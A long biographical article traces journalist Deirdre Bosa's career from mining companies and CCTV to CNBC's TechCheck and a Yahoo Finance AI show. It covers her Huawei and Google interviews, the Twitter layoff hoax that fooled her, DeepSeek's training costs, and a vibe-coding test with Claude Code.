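# Deirdre Bosa: a career in business and technology journalism

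## From mining companies to business television in Asia and Europe

Deirdre Bosa, a business journalist, hosts "Deirdre Bosa Live", a daily programme about artificial intelligence and technology on the financial news site Yahoo Finance. The show began on 9 November 2026 and airs from San Francisco at 4 p.m. Eastern time, when the US stock market closes, as Roush (2026) reported in *Bosa’s new show on AI premieres today* on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism. Bosa moved to Yahoo Finance from CNBC, which she had joined in 2012.

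CNBC is an American business news television network and website. Much of its coverage follows the trading day, with reports on share prices and company results and commentary from chief executives and fund managers. The network also operates outside the United States. CNBC (2026) appointed a head of digital news for the Asia-Pacific region, based in Singapore, where Bosa had once worked for the network.

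Bosa's job title has changed several times, and television job titles have fairly exact meanings. An anchor presents a news programme and leads its interviews. A reporter, or correspondent, is a staff journalist who gathers news on an assigned subject (a "beat") and presents it on other people's programmes. A contributor appears regularly for a network without being on its full-time staff. Bosa has held two of these jobs at once.

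### McGill, Barrick Gold and Rio Tinto

After taking her first degree at McGill University in Montreal, Bosa worked for mining companies before becoming a journalist. The best single record of these years is a 2016 memo to CNBC staff from Nikhil Deogun, then the network's editor in chief, which Talking Biz News printed. Deogun wrote that she had worked for "several multinational corporations" and named Barrick Gold in Toronto and Rio Tinto in Shanghai. Barrick is a Canadian gold producer, and Rio Tinto is an Anglo-Australian group that mines iron ore and other minerals. Her published biographies give neither dates nor job titles for this work, so it is hard to know how close she was to the commercial side of either company.

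In autumn 2010, the University of Hong Kong's Journalism and Media Studies Centre (JMSC) profiled graduates who had become news presenters. Bosa told JMSC (2010) that she arrived at Rio Tinto's Shanghai office one day to find "dozens of reporters camped out in our lobby". The authorities had arrested four of her colleagues on what she remembered as "charges of espionage". She thought that was when she realised she wanted to be "on the other side of news, doing the reporting". She called giving up the industry for journalism "a real leap of faith".

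On 5 July 2009 Chinese security agents detained Stern Hu, an Australian citizen who ran Rio Tinto's iron ore business in Shanghai, and three Chinese colleagues, Wang Yong, Ge Minqiang and Liu Caikui. The arrests were a major international story. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, describes the tensions at the time in *Rio Tinto Employees Charged With Accepting Bribes, Infringing Trade Secrets* (2010). A month earlier Rio Tinto had pulled out of a $19.5 billion deal that would have given Chinalco, a Chinese state-owned aluminium company, an 18 percent stake in it, and the yearly talks between foreign miners and China's steel industry over the price of iron ore were breaking down.

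Bosa's word "espionage" fits the first days of the case but not the outcome. The first accusation was theft of state secrets, an offence that Chinese law defines so loosely that officials can apply it to almost any non-public information. By August 2009 the authorities had replaced it with commercial charges. A Shanghai court convicted all four men on 29 March 2010 of receiving bribes and obtaining commercial secrets. Hu got 10 years in prison, and his colleagues got 14, eight and seven, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rio Tinto exec gets 10 years in China bribery case*. In May an appeals court upheld the convictions of the three Chinese employees, as JURIST reported in *China court upholds convictions of mining employees for stealing commercial secrets* (2010).

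The public evidence for that verdict is stronger on bribery than on commercial secrets. Rio Tinto had defended the men for months, but on the day of the verdict it issued a statement to the London Stock Exchange, *Shanghai employees* (2010), in which the head of its iron ore business accepted that the evidence "showed beyond doubt" that they had taken bribes. The company dismissed them. According to the Los Angeles Times, China's state news agency, Xinhua, put the sum at about $13.6 million and reported that the men had admitted taking it. Rio Tinto declined to comment on the commercial secrets because the court had heard that part of the case behind closed doors and the company had not seen the evidence. Australia's foreign minister complained of "serious unanswered questions" for the same reason.

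### A journalism degree in Hong Kong

By the time of the verdict, Bosa was a student in Hong Kong. She was in the University of Hong Kong (HKU) Master of Journalism class of 2010, under the name Deirdre Wang Morris. HKU's later alumni page, *Journalism alumni cover the world*, lists her among that year's graduates as Deirdre Bosa.

She most valued the course's partnership with ABC News. The American network had started ABC News on Campus in 2008 with five journalism schools in the United States, and in the 2009–10 academic year it added Hong Kong, its first partner abroad. Jim Laurie, who taught broadcasting at JMSC and had been an ABC correspondent for more than 20 years, had proposed the idea, according to JMSC's *ABC News on Campus Project Enters Second Year* (2010). Students pitched stories directly to ABC's editors in New York. ABC News' *Meet the Students from the University of Hong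 Kong* (2010) gives the target as six packages a semester, a package being a finished television report that combines pictures, interviews and narration. A grant paid for some students to report from other parts of Asia.

Bosa belonged to this team, which had been filing stories since December 2009. If she was in it from the beginning, her first work for an American broadcaster came about five months after the arrests at Rio Tinto. The team's subjects that year included white-collar workers in Hong Kong who fought at night, and the Filipino boxer Manny Pacquiao. JMSC credited these stories to the group, so it is unclear which of them she worked on.

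In June 2010 she and six other students spent four days in New York visiting Bloomberg, NBC and ABC. JMSC (2010) reported that executives at both NBC News and ABC News told them nobody would get a job in an American television newsroom without knowing how to shoot and edit video. One of the students, Li Li, explained that a network that once sent three or four people abroad could now send one, who would film, take photographs, write the text and put the report together, at a fraction of the cost of a foreign bureau. At ABC's website the students watched editors rearrange the front page according to how many readers each story had at that moment. Bosa later did a good deal of her own reporting without a crew.

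Bosa advised later students to make as many stories as they could while they still had teachers to help. She told JMSC that nothing compared with going out with classmates and professors to build a package for American television. She also praised an exercise in which one of her teachers, Rusty Todd, made the class write market commentaries under time pressure, which turned out to be similar to her next job.

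### Biz Asia at CCTV News

Within months of finishing the degree, Bosa was in Beijing presenting Biz Asia, the business and finance programme of CCTV News. CCTV News was the English-language channel for viewers abroad of China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster. Her classmate Lorea Solabarrieta, who had been on the New York trip with her, also became a news and business anchor at CCTV.

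Almost everything on record about Bosa's work at the channel comes from her own description in autumn 2010, when she was new there. She wrote, edited and presented live market updates twice a night. These are short bulletins on what shares, currencies and commodities have done and why, and a presenter who also writes them has to decide on the explanation herself, usually within minutes. According to CNBC's 2016 memo, she was a reporter as well as an anchor. She said that going straight into live television was both the best and the worst thing about her new career. The teleprompter could switch off, the live feed could drop out, or she could start coughing mid-broadcast.

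It is awkward for a state broadcaster to cover an economy that the same state directs, but the sources don't show how this affected Bosa. They describe the format of her bulletins, but not what she reported on Chinese companies or policy, or any instructions she may have received from editors.

She also contributed to Fox Business, an American business channel that competes with CNBC. This is the least documented job of her career. The 2016 memo omits it. Other biographies, including the career summary in *Bosa departing CNBC to start AI show* (Roush, 2026), place it before 2012 but give no date, so it may have come before, during or after her time in Beijing.

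### CNBC in Singapore and London

Bosa joined CNBC in 2012. Deogun's memo describes the job as covering "the markets and economies of London and Singapore", and later biographies repeat the phrase almost word for word. None of them gives the order in which she worked in the two cities or the date of any move between them.

In these years Bosa co-anchored three morning programmes. Squawk Box Asia airs as the region's stock markets open. A Milken Institute biography of Oriel Morrison, another of its presenters, describes a show built on interviews with chief executives, asset managers and other people in the news. Squawk Box Europe does the same for the European morning. Worldwide Exchange airs early in the day, New York time, and covers markets around the world before American trading starts. After delivering her own text to a camera in the Beijing bulletins, Bosa now shared a desk with a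 colleague and questioned guests live, for viewers who might be about to buy or sell.

She reported from outside the studio too. The speaker biography in RSA Conference's *Deirdre Bosa*, from 2018, mentions the World Economic Forum in Davos, the yearly gathering of political and business leaders in Switzerland, and CeBIT, a computer trade fair in Germany. It also lists people she had interviewed:

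- Richard Branson, founder of the Virgin group
- James Gorman, then head of the bank Morgan Stanley
- Arianna Huffington, co-founder of the Huffington Post
- Bob Diamond, chief executive of Barclays until 2012
- Bill McDermott, who ran the German software company SAP

An older CNBC biography, copied by the media archive Grabien under the title *Deirdre Bosa*, contains the same passage and still describes her as a contributor. The trips and interviews therefore took place before she returned to the staff in October 2016. Such biographies are written to present their subjects favourably, and a list of famous guests is a poor guide to what she covered on an ordinary morning.

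Technology, her later speciality, was not yet Bosa's beat in this period. CNBC described the job as covering markets and economies. The CeBIT technology fair and McDermott, a software executive, came up in her work because technology was part of business, and any business anchor in Europe would encounter about as much of it in a few years.

### A contributor in Vancouver

At some point Bosa left CNBC's full-time staff. According to Deogun's memo, she then spent "the past 15 months" as a CNBC contributor in Vancouver, appearing frequently on air and online. Counting back from the autumn of 2016 puts the start of that arrangement around the middle of 2015. Adweek, reporting on the same memo, also describes her as a contributor there until the network took her back full time.

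The Aspen Ideas Festival's *Deirdre Bosa*, written after 2023, describes her Vancouver job slightly differently, as "technology correspondent and contributor." The 2016 memo is more reliable because her employer wrote it while she still held the job, and it uses the word "technology" only for the post she was about to take up. She may well have reported on technology companies from Vancouver, since Seattle is a short drive away and someone at CNBC presumably had a reason to think of her for the subject. However, no dated report from those 15 months has been found to confirm this.

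Bosa's remarks in a video for the University of Hong Kong (HKU) give some idea of working without a bureau. She tells students that a journalist has to be resourceful and open to new technology, and gives as examples a selfie stick and the camera in her living room. She turns the camera to show the room and adds, "yes, I can and I do report in my slippers". The video has no date, and HKU labels her "CNBC West Coast, USA", which does not quite fit Vancouver. It also features a 2015 graduate already working in television, so it cannot be much older than her Vancouver period. The scene fits a contributor working from home better than a reporter with a newsroom, but that is a guess.

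The arrangement ended on 1 October 2016, when she rejoined CNBC's staff as a technology reporter in San Francisco.

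## Technology reporter in San Francisco and anchor of TechCheck

Bosa rejoined CNBC's staff in October 2016 to cover technology. She had previously covered the markets of whichever city she worked in.

According to Roush, Bosa covered Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the Chinese phone and network equipment maker Huawei, and three younger firms, Uber, Airbnb and the shared-office company WeWork. The last three were still private in 2016 and did not have to publish quarterly accounts as Amazon did, so a reporter depended more on investors, employees and leaks. Uber went public in 2019 and Airbnb in 2020, while WeWork tried in 2019 and had to withdraw. Covering Alibaba and Huawei also involved Chinese politics, which was familiar to Bosa.

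A list of assignments like this doesn't identify the stories she reported before other journalists. One long interview from the period shows how she worked.

### Questioning the founder of Huawei

On 19 June 2019 Bosa interviewed Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder and chief executive, in Shenzhen. A month earlier the US government had put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. The full exchange is in Huawei's *In His Own Words*, a collection of Ren's interviews. Huawei had an interest in how its founder came across, but it kept many passages where Bosa tells Ren that he hasn't answered her.

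Money was one of the first subjects Bosa raised with Ren. Earlier that week, he had said that American restrictions would cost Huawei $30 billion in revenue. *Huawei CEO admits growth will decline for at least two years* describes the discussion where he said this, "A coffee with Ren", which the state-owned channel CGTN broadcast. (CGTN is the later name of CCTV News, Bosa's old employer.) Ren told Bosa that the $30 billion was "just a small thing". Huawei had planned for revenue of $135 billion in 2019 and would still take in about $100 billion. Bosa answered that the loss was nearly a third of the previous year's revenue, and asked about the employees, who own shares in the company and receive dividends. Ren replied that salaries would not fall. He added that he had asked his finance team to stop reporting to him so that he could spend more time on technology.

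Bosa then asked about Android, the Google operating system that Huawei's phones stood to lose under the export ban. Ren said that Huawei could use its own system and its growth would recover. Bosa asked whether customers would accept that, pointing out that Huawei was already promising refunds in the Philippines if its phones could not run Google and Facebook apps. Ren talked about the phones' cameras, which did not depend on Google. She asked how he could be certain, and he said that Huawei's customer numbers were still rising. She apologised and repeated the question, and he cited his 80,000 research staff. When she asked again, he acknowledged that "a certain number of customers may not choose Huawei", but said that others would.

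The question mattered, though this was a slow way to get a small concession and a viewer might have found it tiresome. Five days later Ren spoke to the Financial Times, in an interview that Huawei printed in the same volume. He said that Hongmeng, the company's new operating system, was not made for mobile phones, and that a robust ecosystem of apps and developers takes two to three years to build. He also admitted that Huawei had not expected its consumer business to suffer more than its network business. He had called the consumer business "peripheral" in his interview with Bosa, and she had objected that Huawei's own results showed it to be the largest and fastest-growing part of the company.

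She used the same method on Huawei's relations with the Chinese government, the issue behind most American suspicion of the company. Ren said that Huawei's problems were too small to raise with the country's leaders and that it needed no help. Bosa replied that she was asking whether he spoke to Chinese officials, not whether he wanted their help. When she put it to him that he did not discuss Huawei's business with them at all, he answered "That's correct", and compared Huawei to the less favoured of two children, who grows up tougher than the spoiled one. Bosa said that if the government was the parent, surely the child would talk to it, and told him she found the denial hard to believe. Outsiders could not check the denial, but Ren had now made it on the record and without qualification.

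Bosa also asked whether Huawei would set up an autonomous subsidiary outside China, beyond the reach of Chinese law. Ren said no. She asked whether it was fair that his daughter, Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou, was awaiting an extradition hearing in her own home in Canada while Canadians detained in China had no such comforts. He called that a matter between countries.

Near the end, Ren complimented Bosa on her "sharp" questions and said he had avoided none of them. "With all due respect, I disagree," she said, and listed two he had avoided. A moment earlier, Ren had explained that he was giving interviews after years of silence because his public relations staff wanted to improve Huawei's coverage worldwide. He considered over 90 percent of that coverage relatively negative when the effort began, and said the positive share had since reached about 27 percent. The interview was therefore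 part of a publicity campaign, and Bosa knew it, since she had asked him why he was sitting down with an American journalist if he didn't care about the American market.

The interview had no visible effect on the dispute. In June Bosa had pressed Ren for his plan to do without American suppliers and complained that she "still" had no answer. By late September he had given part of one, saying that Huawei made base stations, the radio equipment of a mobile network, without American parts. He also had a new proposal for Washington, which Elegant (2019) reported for Fortune in *Huawei CEO Has an Elaborate Plan to Create a 5G Rival*.

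### An hour of technology at 11 a.m.

In February 2021 CNBC announced TechCheck, a new programme with Bosa as one of its three anchors. It would replace Squawk Alley, another technology show, which had aired from 11 a.m. to noon Eastern time since May 2014. In June 2020 Dan Colarusso, CNBC's senior vice president for business news, had promised that Squawk Alley would have "strong West Coast components", and Adweek treated TechCheck as the delayed result.

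The main change was that the programme had anchors on both coasts, a first for CNBC according to Variety's report, which Talking Biz News summarised. Carl Quintanilla and Jon Fortt, the anchors of Squawk Alley, stayed in the East, and Bosa joined them from San Francisco. Julia Boorstin, CNBC's senior media and entertainment reporter, covered streaming and social media from Los Angeles. Bosa was returning to anchoring after more than four years as a reporter, and the 11 a.m. start in New York meant she went on air at 8 a.m. in California.

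Colarusso described the audience as investors who "have embraced a broad universe of technology stocks". The hour-long live programme was to cover the FAANG companies (Facebook, Amazon, Apple, Netflix and Google), firms that had recently gone public, and start-ups. Executives also wanted it to cover technology in energy, transport, gaming and media. It took an investor's view of the industry, and would more often explain how a new chip or app might affect a share price than how the product worked.

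CNBC postponed the premiere by a week, to Monday 12 April 2021. The guests that CNBC advertised that morning fit the plan closely:

- Pat Gelsinger, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, on a White House meeting that day about the shortage of semiconductors
- Reid Hoffman, co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the investment firm Greylock, on bitcoin and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive of Uber, on record figures at his company

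Khosrowshahi's company had been on Bosa's beat for years. The show's recurring features included "RealityCheck" and "CrowdSource", a slot for viewers' comments. Even the two East Coast anchors appeared to be working from separate rooms, probably because of the pandemic, according to NewscastStudio's *CNBC’s ‘TechCheck’ combines network’s traditional 3D look with unexpected elements*. So the anchors talked to each other over video links from the first day.

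Fortt explained what he wanted from the programme in a launch essay for his newsletter, Fortt Knox's *TechCheck*. He was one of three anchors and wrote only for himself, but his account is more specific than the network's publicity. The first of his two priorities was "authority", by which he meant that TechCheck should tell people which technology story mattered most that day, and why. He thought there were plenty of headlines but little in-depth coverage.

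His second priority, "modularity", was more unusual for a television presenter. Fortt wanted TechCheck to be a brand that belonged as much online as on air. He would count it a success if a loyal audience followed its digital work, came to CNBC's events and was "mostly unaware" of the television hour. He had already built Fortt Knox from a podcast into a video series that ran mainly on LinkedIn. He had also spent his early career at newspapers and magazines as they lost advertising to the internet, so he had reason not to tie a new project to a single medium.

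### The Twitter hoax

Bosa made the best-known error of her career while on TechCheck. Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter on Thursday 27 October 2022 and immediately dismissed several top executives, including the chief executive, Parag Agrawal. Wider job cuts were expected. On Friday morning Bosa was outside the company's San Francisco headquarters, where two men carrying boxes of belongings told reporters that Twitter had just laid them off. Bosa tweeted, "It's happening … Entire team of data engineers let go," and added that the men were two of them.

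Neither man had ever worked at Twitter. They gave their names as Rahul Ligma and Daniel Johnson, and "Ligma" is the set-up for a crude internet joke. Alex Heath of The Verge, a technology news site, reported the same day that nobody called Rahul Ligma was in Twitter's email or internal messaging system (cited in Roush, 2022, *CNBC, Bloomberg run headlines of Twitter layoffs based on fake workers*). The men also fooled Bloomberg and the local ABC station, KGO-TV.

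Later on Friday, Bosa posted that CNBC had "not been able to confirm" that the men were employees or that Twitter had laid off anyone that day. Daily Hive reproduced the post and complained that it did not clearly debunk the story. On Monday 31 October, Bosa apologized on air. "I didn't do enough to confirm who they were," she said, according to The Daily Beast's *CNBC Anchor Apologizes for Getting Duped by Twitter Layoff Trolls*. "They got me, and that is on me." Mediaite's *CNBC Anchor Apologizes for Getting Duped* reports that she had deleted the original post but published a screenshot of it beside the video of her apology so that people could see what she was correcting.

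The criticism in *How two guys trolled reporters outside Twitter* (One Man and His Blog, 2022) seems fair. Bosa had published what was essentially a single-source story with no caveat, which the writer, a commentator on journalism, blamed on the excitement of reporting live while posting on social media. The story was easy to believe because layoffs were coming. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk planned to cut more than a quarter of the jobs. But Bosa's post made a claim about a whole team based on the word of two strangers whose employment nobody had checked. Adding "they say" would have been accurate and taken no time. In her second correction, she at least identified the exact failure and took the blame by name, after writing only "we" in a Friday post.

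### From a programme to a franchise

TechCheck lasted less than two years as a programme. KC Sullivan, CNBC's president, announced its end early in 2023 in a staff memo that Talking Biz News (2023) printed, and the last edition aired on 17 February. Squawk on the Street, CNBC's morning markets show from the New York Stock Exchange, took over the hour, with Quintanilla and Sara Eisen as anchors. This roughly restored the schedule from before May 2014, when Squawk Alley replaced the third hour of the same show. CNBC later renamed the hour again, as NewscastStudio's *CNBC rebrands 11 a.m. hour as ‘Money Movers’* describes.

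Sullivan gave a general reason, writing that CNBC was investing in its "core content of business news and personal finance" and should put its strengths where "the markets and viewers need them the most". The new hour would offer analysis of the markets and the economy. He had cancelled Shepard Smith's evening news programme on similar grounds in late 2022, which TheWrap's *Shepard Smith’s CNBC Show Canceled as Network Refocuses Hour on Business News* calls his first shake-up of the network. The reason fits Smith's general news show better than TechCheck, which was already business news. Technology shares had fallen heavily in 2022, which may have reduced the appeal of a show built for people excited about them, but Sullivan did not mention the fall, ratings or costs.

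He did argue that the name was worth keeping because technology still mattered to the markets. TechCheck would become a "franchise", with several segments a day inside other CNBC programmes, plus videos and social media. Bosa would anchor it from San Francisco. It would also include Boorstin's reporting from Los Angeles and digital work by Quintanilla and Fortt. But Quintanilla now had the new markets hour, and Fortt moved to Closing Bell: Overtime, a programme about the end of the trading day. Bosa was the only one of the three whose main job was still TechCheck.

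Bosa kept her title after February 2023, but her job changed. Until then she had co-presented a live hour-long programme with two colleagues. Afterwards she had no programme of her own and presented segments of a few minutes each on other people's. This was closer to a correspondent's job, although the segments had their own brand. The Aspen Ideas Festival later used CNBC's new description, introducing her as anchor of the network's "tech-industry franchise".

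Fortt had hoped for a TechCheck that did not depend on its television hour, and he partly got it. The name outlived the hour, but much of the work that carried it was still television. The online videos gave Bosa more room. The media database Prowly lists one in which the banker Michael Grimes looks back on Google's stock market debut twenty years later. Another, about the chipmaker Nvidia, covers how the networking equipment maker Cisco became the world's most valuable company in the late 1990s and whether another bubble was forming.

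## How AI became her main subject

TechCheck's last hour-long television broadcast aired less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Bosa soon began to cover AI more and her other subjects less. TechCheck's podcast listing has 20 episodes between 15 December 2025 and 17 February 2026, and 19 mention AI in the title or summary. The other episode was about Waymo's driverless taxis, which had stopped in the streets during a San Francisco blackout.

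Bosa did not present all of these episodes, so the count reflects the franchise's coverage more than hers. Her work on AI is easier to judge from the pieces published under her name.

### Asking Google what AI would do to search

On 14 May 2024, Bosa interviewed Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent Alphabet, after the opening speech at Google's annual developer conference. Google had just announced AI Overviews, answers written by its Gemini AI model that appear above the usual search links, and expected them to reach more than a billion people by the end of the year. CNBC (2024) published the full transcript.

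Several of her early questions were about money. Google earns much of its income from ads beside search results, and an answer at the top of the page pushes the links down. Bosa asked whether advertisers were ready, and then whether the new answers led to more clicks or fewer. Pichai said that usage was rising and that Google had increased traffic to other sites over the year. That didn't settle the question, because people can search more and still click less per search. In 2019 Bosa had asked Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, essentially the same question four times, but this time she moved on to the business model.

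Bosa pressed Pichai harder on costs. She cited an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that a ChatGPT conversation could cost up to 1,000 times as much as a simple search, and said that serving AI answers to a billion people had to be expensive. Pichai had already told her that Google had cut the cost of serving those answers by 80 percent. He added that its models had become about 80 times more efficient in a year. An 80 percent cut reduces a cost to a fifth, so the two figures must measure different things, but Bosa did not ask what each one measured. She got him to agree that the new kind of search would not raise Google's costs materially, a claim that shareholders watching could check against the company's later accounts.

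Her best question was about training data. A report had found that OpenAI trained a model on huge amounts of video from YouTube, which Google owns. Bosa asked Pichai if he would sue. He said the question was for OpenAI to answer and that Google normally sorted out such things with the companies involved. When she asked whether Google was trying to find out if OpenAI had broken its terms, he said there were processes for that but added, "I'm not exactly familiar."

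Bosa also pressed Pichai on whether Google could move faster with Project Astra, its prototype of an assistant that uses a camera to process its surroundings. OpenAI had presented a talking assistant the day before. Pichai promised that Google would roll Astra out widely within a year. Over the following year, Google brought Astra's camera feature to its Gemini phone app, though in a simpler form than the glasses in the demonstration.

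Among the guests in her best-documented interviews, Pichai comes closest to heading an AI laboratory, since Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. The others mostly ran companies that built products on AI models. Bosa's colleague MacKenzie Sigalos interviewed Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, for a CNBC episode of 2 January 2026.

### DeepSeek's $6 million model

Bosa's report on the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, *How China's New AI Model DeepSeek Is Threatening U.S. Dominance* (Bosa, 2025), came out on Friday 24 January 2025. It runs for 40 minutes, of which the first 15 are the report and the rest is her full interview with Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity. Jasmine Wu, Laura Batchelor and Drew Troast produced it. According to its description, DeepSeek had released a free large language model in late December and said it had built the model in only two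 months for less than $6 million, using less powerful chips than its American rivals had.

The model was called V3. DeepSeek published its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware could run it. On 20 January, four days before Bosa's report, the company released R1, which was built on V3 and trained to reason through a problem before answering. R1 caused much of the alarm that week, but the cost figure was for V3.

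According to Bosa's description, the model beat Meta's Llama 3.1, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in third-party tests of problem-solving, mathematics and coding. This was an achievement for a little-known laboratory. But these comparisons don't support the description's broader claim that DeepSeek's models could outperform "America's best", because OpenAI had already released o1, a reasoning model stronger than GPT-4o at mathematics and coding. DeepSeek's answer to o1 was R1, which roughly matched it on DeepSeek's own tests.

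The cost figure comes from a simple calculation in DeepSeek's technical report. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of work by Nvidia H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's leading AI chip with slower links between chips, made to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per chip per hour:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The company used 2,048 of these chips. Dividing the hours among them gives about 57 days, so the "two months" and the "$6 million" both come from the same count of chip hours. Part of the saving came from the design of V3, which uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each piece of text it processes, greatly reducing the arithmetic.

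DeepSeek said in its report that the sum covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. The figure was therefore a fair estimate of the cost of renting the hardware and repeating the final run for someone who already knew exactly how, but a poor guide to the cost of building a laboratory that could develop the model.

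Most of the dispute came from comparing this number with the entire budgets of American companies. SemiAnalysis, the firm Bosa had cited to Pichai, estimated a week after her report that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. That was an outsider's estimate, and the servers were also used for other work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. Amodei was a competitor arguing for tighter export controls, but his figure is more comparable to DeepSeek's. It makes DeepSeek's final run several times cheaper, a large difference but far smaller than the hundredfold gap that many people took from the headlines.

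CNBC's description correctly attributed the $6 million figure to DeepSeek but did not explain that it covered only the final training run. It also said that the release called into question the technology companies' "massive spend" on models and data centres. Readers needed the missing detail to judge that claim, because a company with a cheap final run may still need a large budget. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more on infrastructure in 2025 than in 2024.

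Srinivas was a well-informed guest with a commercial interest in the subject. Perplexity builds its search service partly on other companies' models, so it stood to benefit from cheap, freely available ones, and it soon offered R1 to its own users. He was better placed to judge how useful the models were than whether America's leading laboratories were in trouble.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, which removed nearly $600 billion from its value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq Composite index fell about 3 percent. McCartney, Croucher and Burman (2025) reported in *The Race for AI Dominance*, for Newsweek, that DeepSeek's assistant overtook ChatGPT that day as the top free app in Apple's American store, and they put the damage to American technology companies at about a trillion dollars. There is no reason to think that Bosa's video caused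 any of this, since investors had R1, the app and a week of discussion in the industry to react to. But her report shows that she had recognised the story as a threat to American technology shares before investors did, and had made a long programme about it.

TechCheck returned to the subject a year later, in an episode of 28 January 2026 for which CNBC named no presenter. The episode argued that China's next surprise would come from hardware, with Chinese companies combining adequate domestic chips with cheap power and selling the result to countries that wanted AI immediately. This was a more careful account of the competition than a story about a single cheap model. Bosa had followed Chinese technology since covering Alibaba and Huawei.

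### Building a substitute for Monday.com

On 5 February 2026 CNBC published a test in which Bosa and a colleague, neither of them a programmer, used Anthropic's Claude Code to build a substitute for Monday.com. The service, from an Israeli company then worth about $5 billion, lets teams keep their projects on shared boards, with an owner, a status and a deadline for each task.

This way of working is called vibe coding, which means making software by describing it in plain language to an AI tool that writes the code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the phrase in February 2025 for projects in which he accepted the AI's code without reading it. Many professionals dislike the term. In an Associated Press story that Fortune (2025) carried, some engineers who used AI all day refused to call their work vibe coding because they were still responsible for the result. Bosa and her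 colleague were vibe coding in Karpathy's original sense, since people who don't program can't check the code.

With a tool such as Claude Code, the user types a request and the AI writes the files. It can then run the program, read any error messages and fix the code. The user tries the result and asks for changes. According to the same Associated Press story, Stanford researchers found that AI tools could solve about 72 percent of a set of coding problems by 2024, up from just over 4 percent a year earlier. Two reporters would have had little chance of making something similar in 2023.

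Monday.com sells software as a service, meaning customers subscribe to it and use it over the internet. The vendor runs the servers, fixes faults and releases new versions. Investors used to value such companies highly because most customers renew, which makes next year's income fairly predictable.

By the time of the test they had been losing that confidence for months. Calcalist's *SaaS rout deepens as AI fears hammer Wix and monday.com* (2026) reported in the first weeks of the year that Monday.com had lost close to 60 percent of its value in six months, including nearly 10 percent in one day after Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work. The median software company had gone from trading at more than seven times its yearly revenue at the start of 2025 to less than five. On 22 January Bosa had discussed the threat to software companies on TechCheck with Amjad Masad,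 chief executive of the vibe-coding company Replit, who had an obvious interest in that threat being real.

Many investors reasoned, according to Fortune (2026), that companies would use AI models to do the work for which they had been buying specialised software, or would use coding agents to build software that fitted their needs. Either way, they would stop paying their old vendors. The investment firm Activant Capital asked why anyone would pay $50,000 a year for something they could recreate with a $20-a-month Claude subscription and some persistence. The subscription costs $240 a year, so even a much worse copy might seem good value.

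Activant itself thought this too simple, arguing that vibe coding quickly produces a prototype of what the user sees, but that a software product is much more than that. A contributor to *Software really is dying*, a discussion on the Mac Power Users forum, had vibe coded a reporting app that made Monday.com more useful to him. He would not try to replace the service itself, because of its security features and its audit trails, which record who changed what and when. A company that has to explain a decision to a regulator needs such a record, even if three people planning an event don't.

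Trust is a problem even when a copy has all the right features. *In the age of vibe coding, trust is the real bottleneck* (Goldman, 2026), published in Fortune, described developers releasing AI-written code at great speed. Start-ups such as Qodo had built a business on reviewing that code, and Calcalist reported that many engineers expected to spend 2027 cleaning up the code AI had produced in 2026. Someone who cannot read the code depends on the AI both to write it and to find its faults. A subscription also pays for a vendor that provides support and shares the blame when data leaks.

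These objections are strong for large companies and weaker for small ones. The newsletter post *Monday's Retreat* argued that AI tools could already give a small business a decent alternative, though it doubted that many mainstream companies would build their own. It also pointed out that Monday.com's appeal had always been that customers could improvise their own tools without writing code, which vibe coding also lets them do. The missing features are software too, so an amateur can ask for more of them as coding agents improve, but there is still nobody outside the company to hold responsible.

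The test is good evidence for one step in the investors' argument, that people without training could now make a usable imitation of a commercial product. A demonstration by two reporters is more persuasive on this point than a promise from Anthropic or Replit. But they tried only once, with a product that was easy to imitate. *Monday's Retreat* called building your own Monday.com the "hello world" of vibe coding, after the trivial program that beginners write first. The result might have been quite different with software for payroll or hospital records.

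It could not show that businesses would cancel their subscriptions. Showing that would require knowing how many customers left, whether they stayed away after a year of maintaining their own copy, and how many used the threat of leaving to get a lower price. Calcalist had one anecdote about a cancellation, from the founder of Base44, who was selling the vibe-coding tool involved. He said that a customer had ended a $350,000 contract with the software company Salesforce after recreating the product with AI.

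More than one thing could explain what happened to Monday.com afterwards. By 2 March its value had fallen to $3.8 billion, less than three times its $1.3 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to 20VC's *Monday.com CEO on Is SaaS Dead* (2026). The interviewer listed six threats to the business, starting with vibe coding. In July the company began cutting about 620 jobs, a fifth of its staff. Its co-chief executive Eran Zinman denied that the aim was to reduce costs or replace people with AI, according to Kovar (2026) in *Monday.com Cuts 20 Percent Of Workforce As AI Transformation Reshapes Business*. By August Monday.com was also working with Anthropic, whose tool Bosa had used to imitate it. Anthropic's *How monday.com transformed its platform into an agent-first product* describes a service where customers can assign tasks to Claude on the same boards as their human colleagues.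 This is a supplier's account of a happy customer, but it suggests that subscription software could survive as the place where people and AI agents divide up work.

### Her own views on AI

Bosa has said little in her own voice about AI safety or how governments should regulate AI. Her clearest opinions are about products and competition, and she tends to express them in her questions. In May 2024 she told Pichai it felt as though the industry was "moving out of the era of chatbots" and into that of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. This was a good call at a time when agents were mostly demonstrations. She also told him that Astra had obviously worked better through glasses than through a phone.

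When she asked Pichai in that interview whether Google could move faster, she may have wanted it to or may have been putting the shareholders' complaint to him. The question implied that being slow was the problem. She asked nothing about safety, including what could go wrong with an assistant that constantly watches its surroundings, which was normal for an interview on a markets programme.

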